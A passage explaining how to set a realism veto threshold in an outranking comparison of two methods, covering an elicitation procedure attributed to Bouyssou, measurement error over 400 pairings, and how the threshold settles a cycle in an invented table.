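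Choosing a realism veto threshold of 0.12 instead of 0.16 requires a judgement about the criteria, which can't be derived from axioms, although axioms can make a rule coherent. Bouyssou describes a way to reach that judgement. The evaluator imagines two methods. The first is better on every criterion except realism, where it is among the worst and the second is among the best. If the evaluator would still judge the first at least as good overall, realism gets no veto. Otherwise, the evaluator narrows the realism gap until the first is judged at least as good, and sets the threshold slightly above that gap. The evaluator should repeat the exercise at different levels of realism, because a drop from 0.50 to 0.38 may matter less than one from 0.14 to 0.02.

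Measurement error complicates any threshold. With 400 pairings per method, the estimated gap between A and B would fall below 0.12 about 13% of the time, and the cycle would return. With the threshold at 0.16, chance would trigger the veto about 35% of the time.

In the invented table, the result depends only on whether the realism veto threshold is above 0.15. At 0.15 or below, B is the only method that nothing outranks, and above 0.15 the cycle remains. The evaluator therefore only has to decide whether B's 0.15 lead in realism is large enough to stop A from outranking B, despite A's 20 extra risk cells and more varied attacks. That is still a trade-off between criteria, but it concerns one pair of methods and needs only a yes or no.
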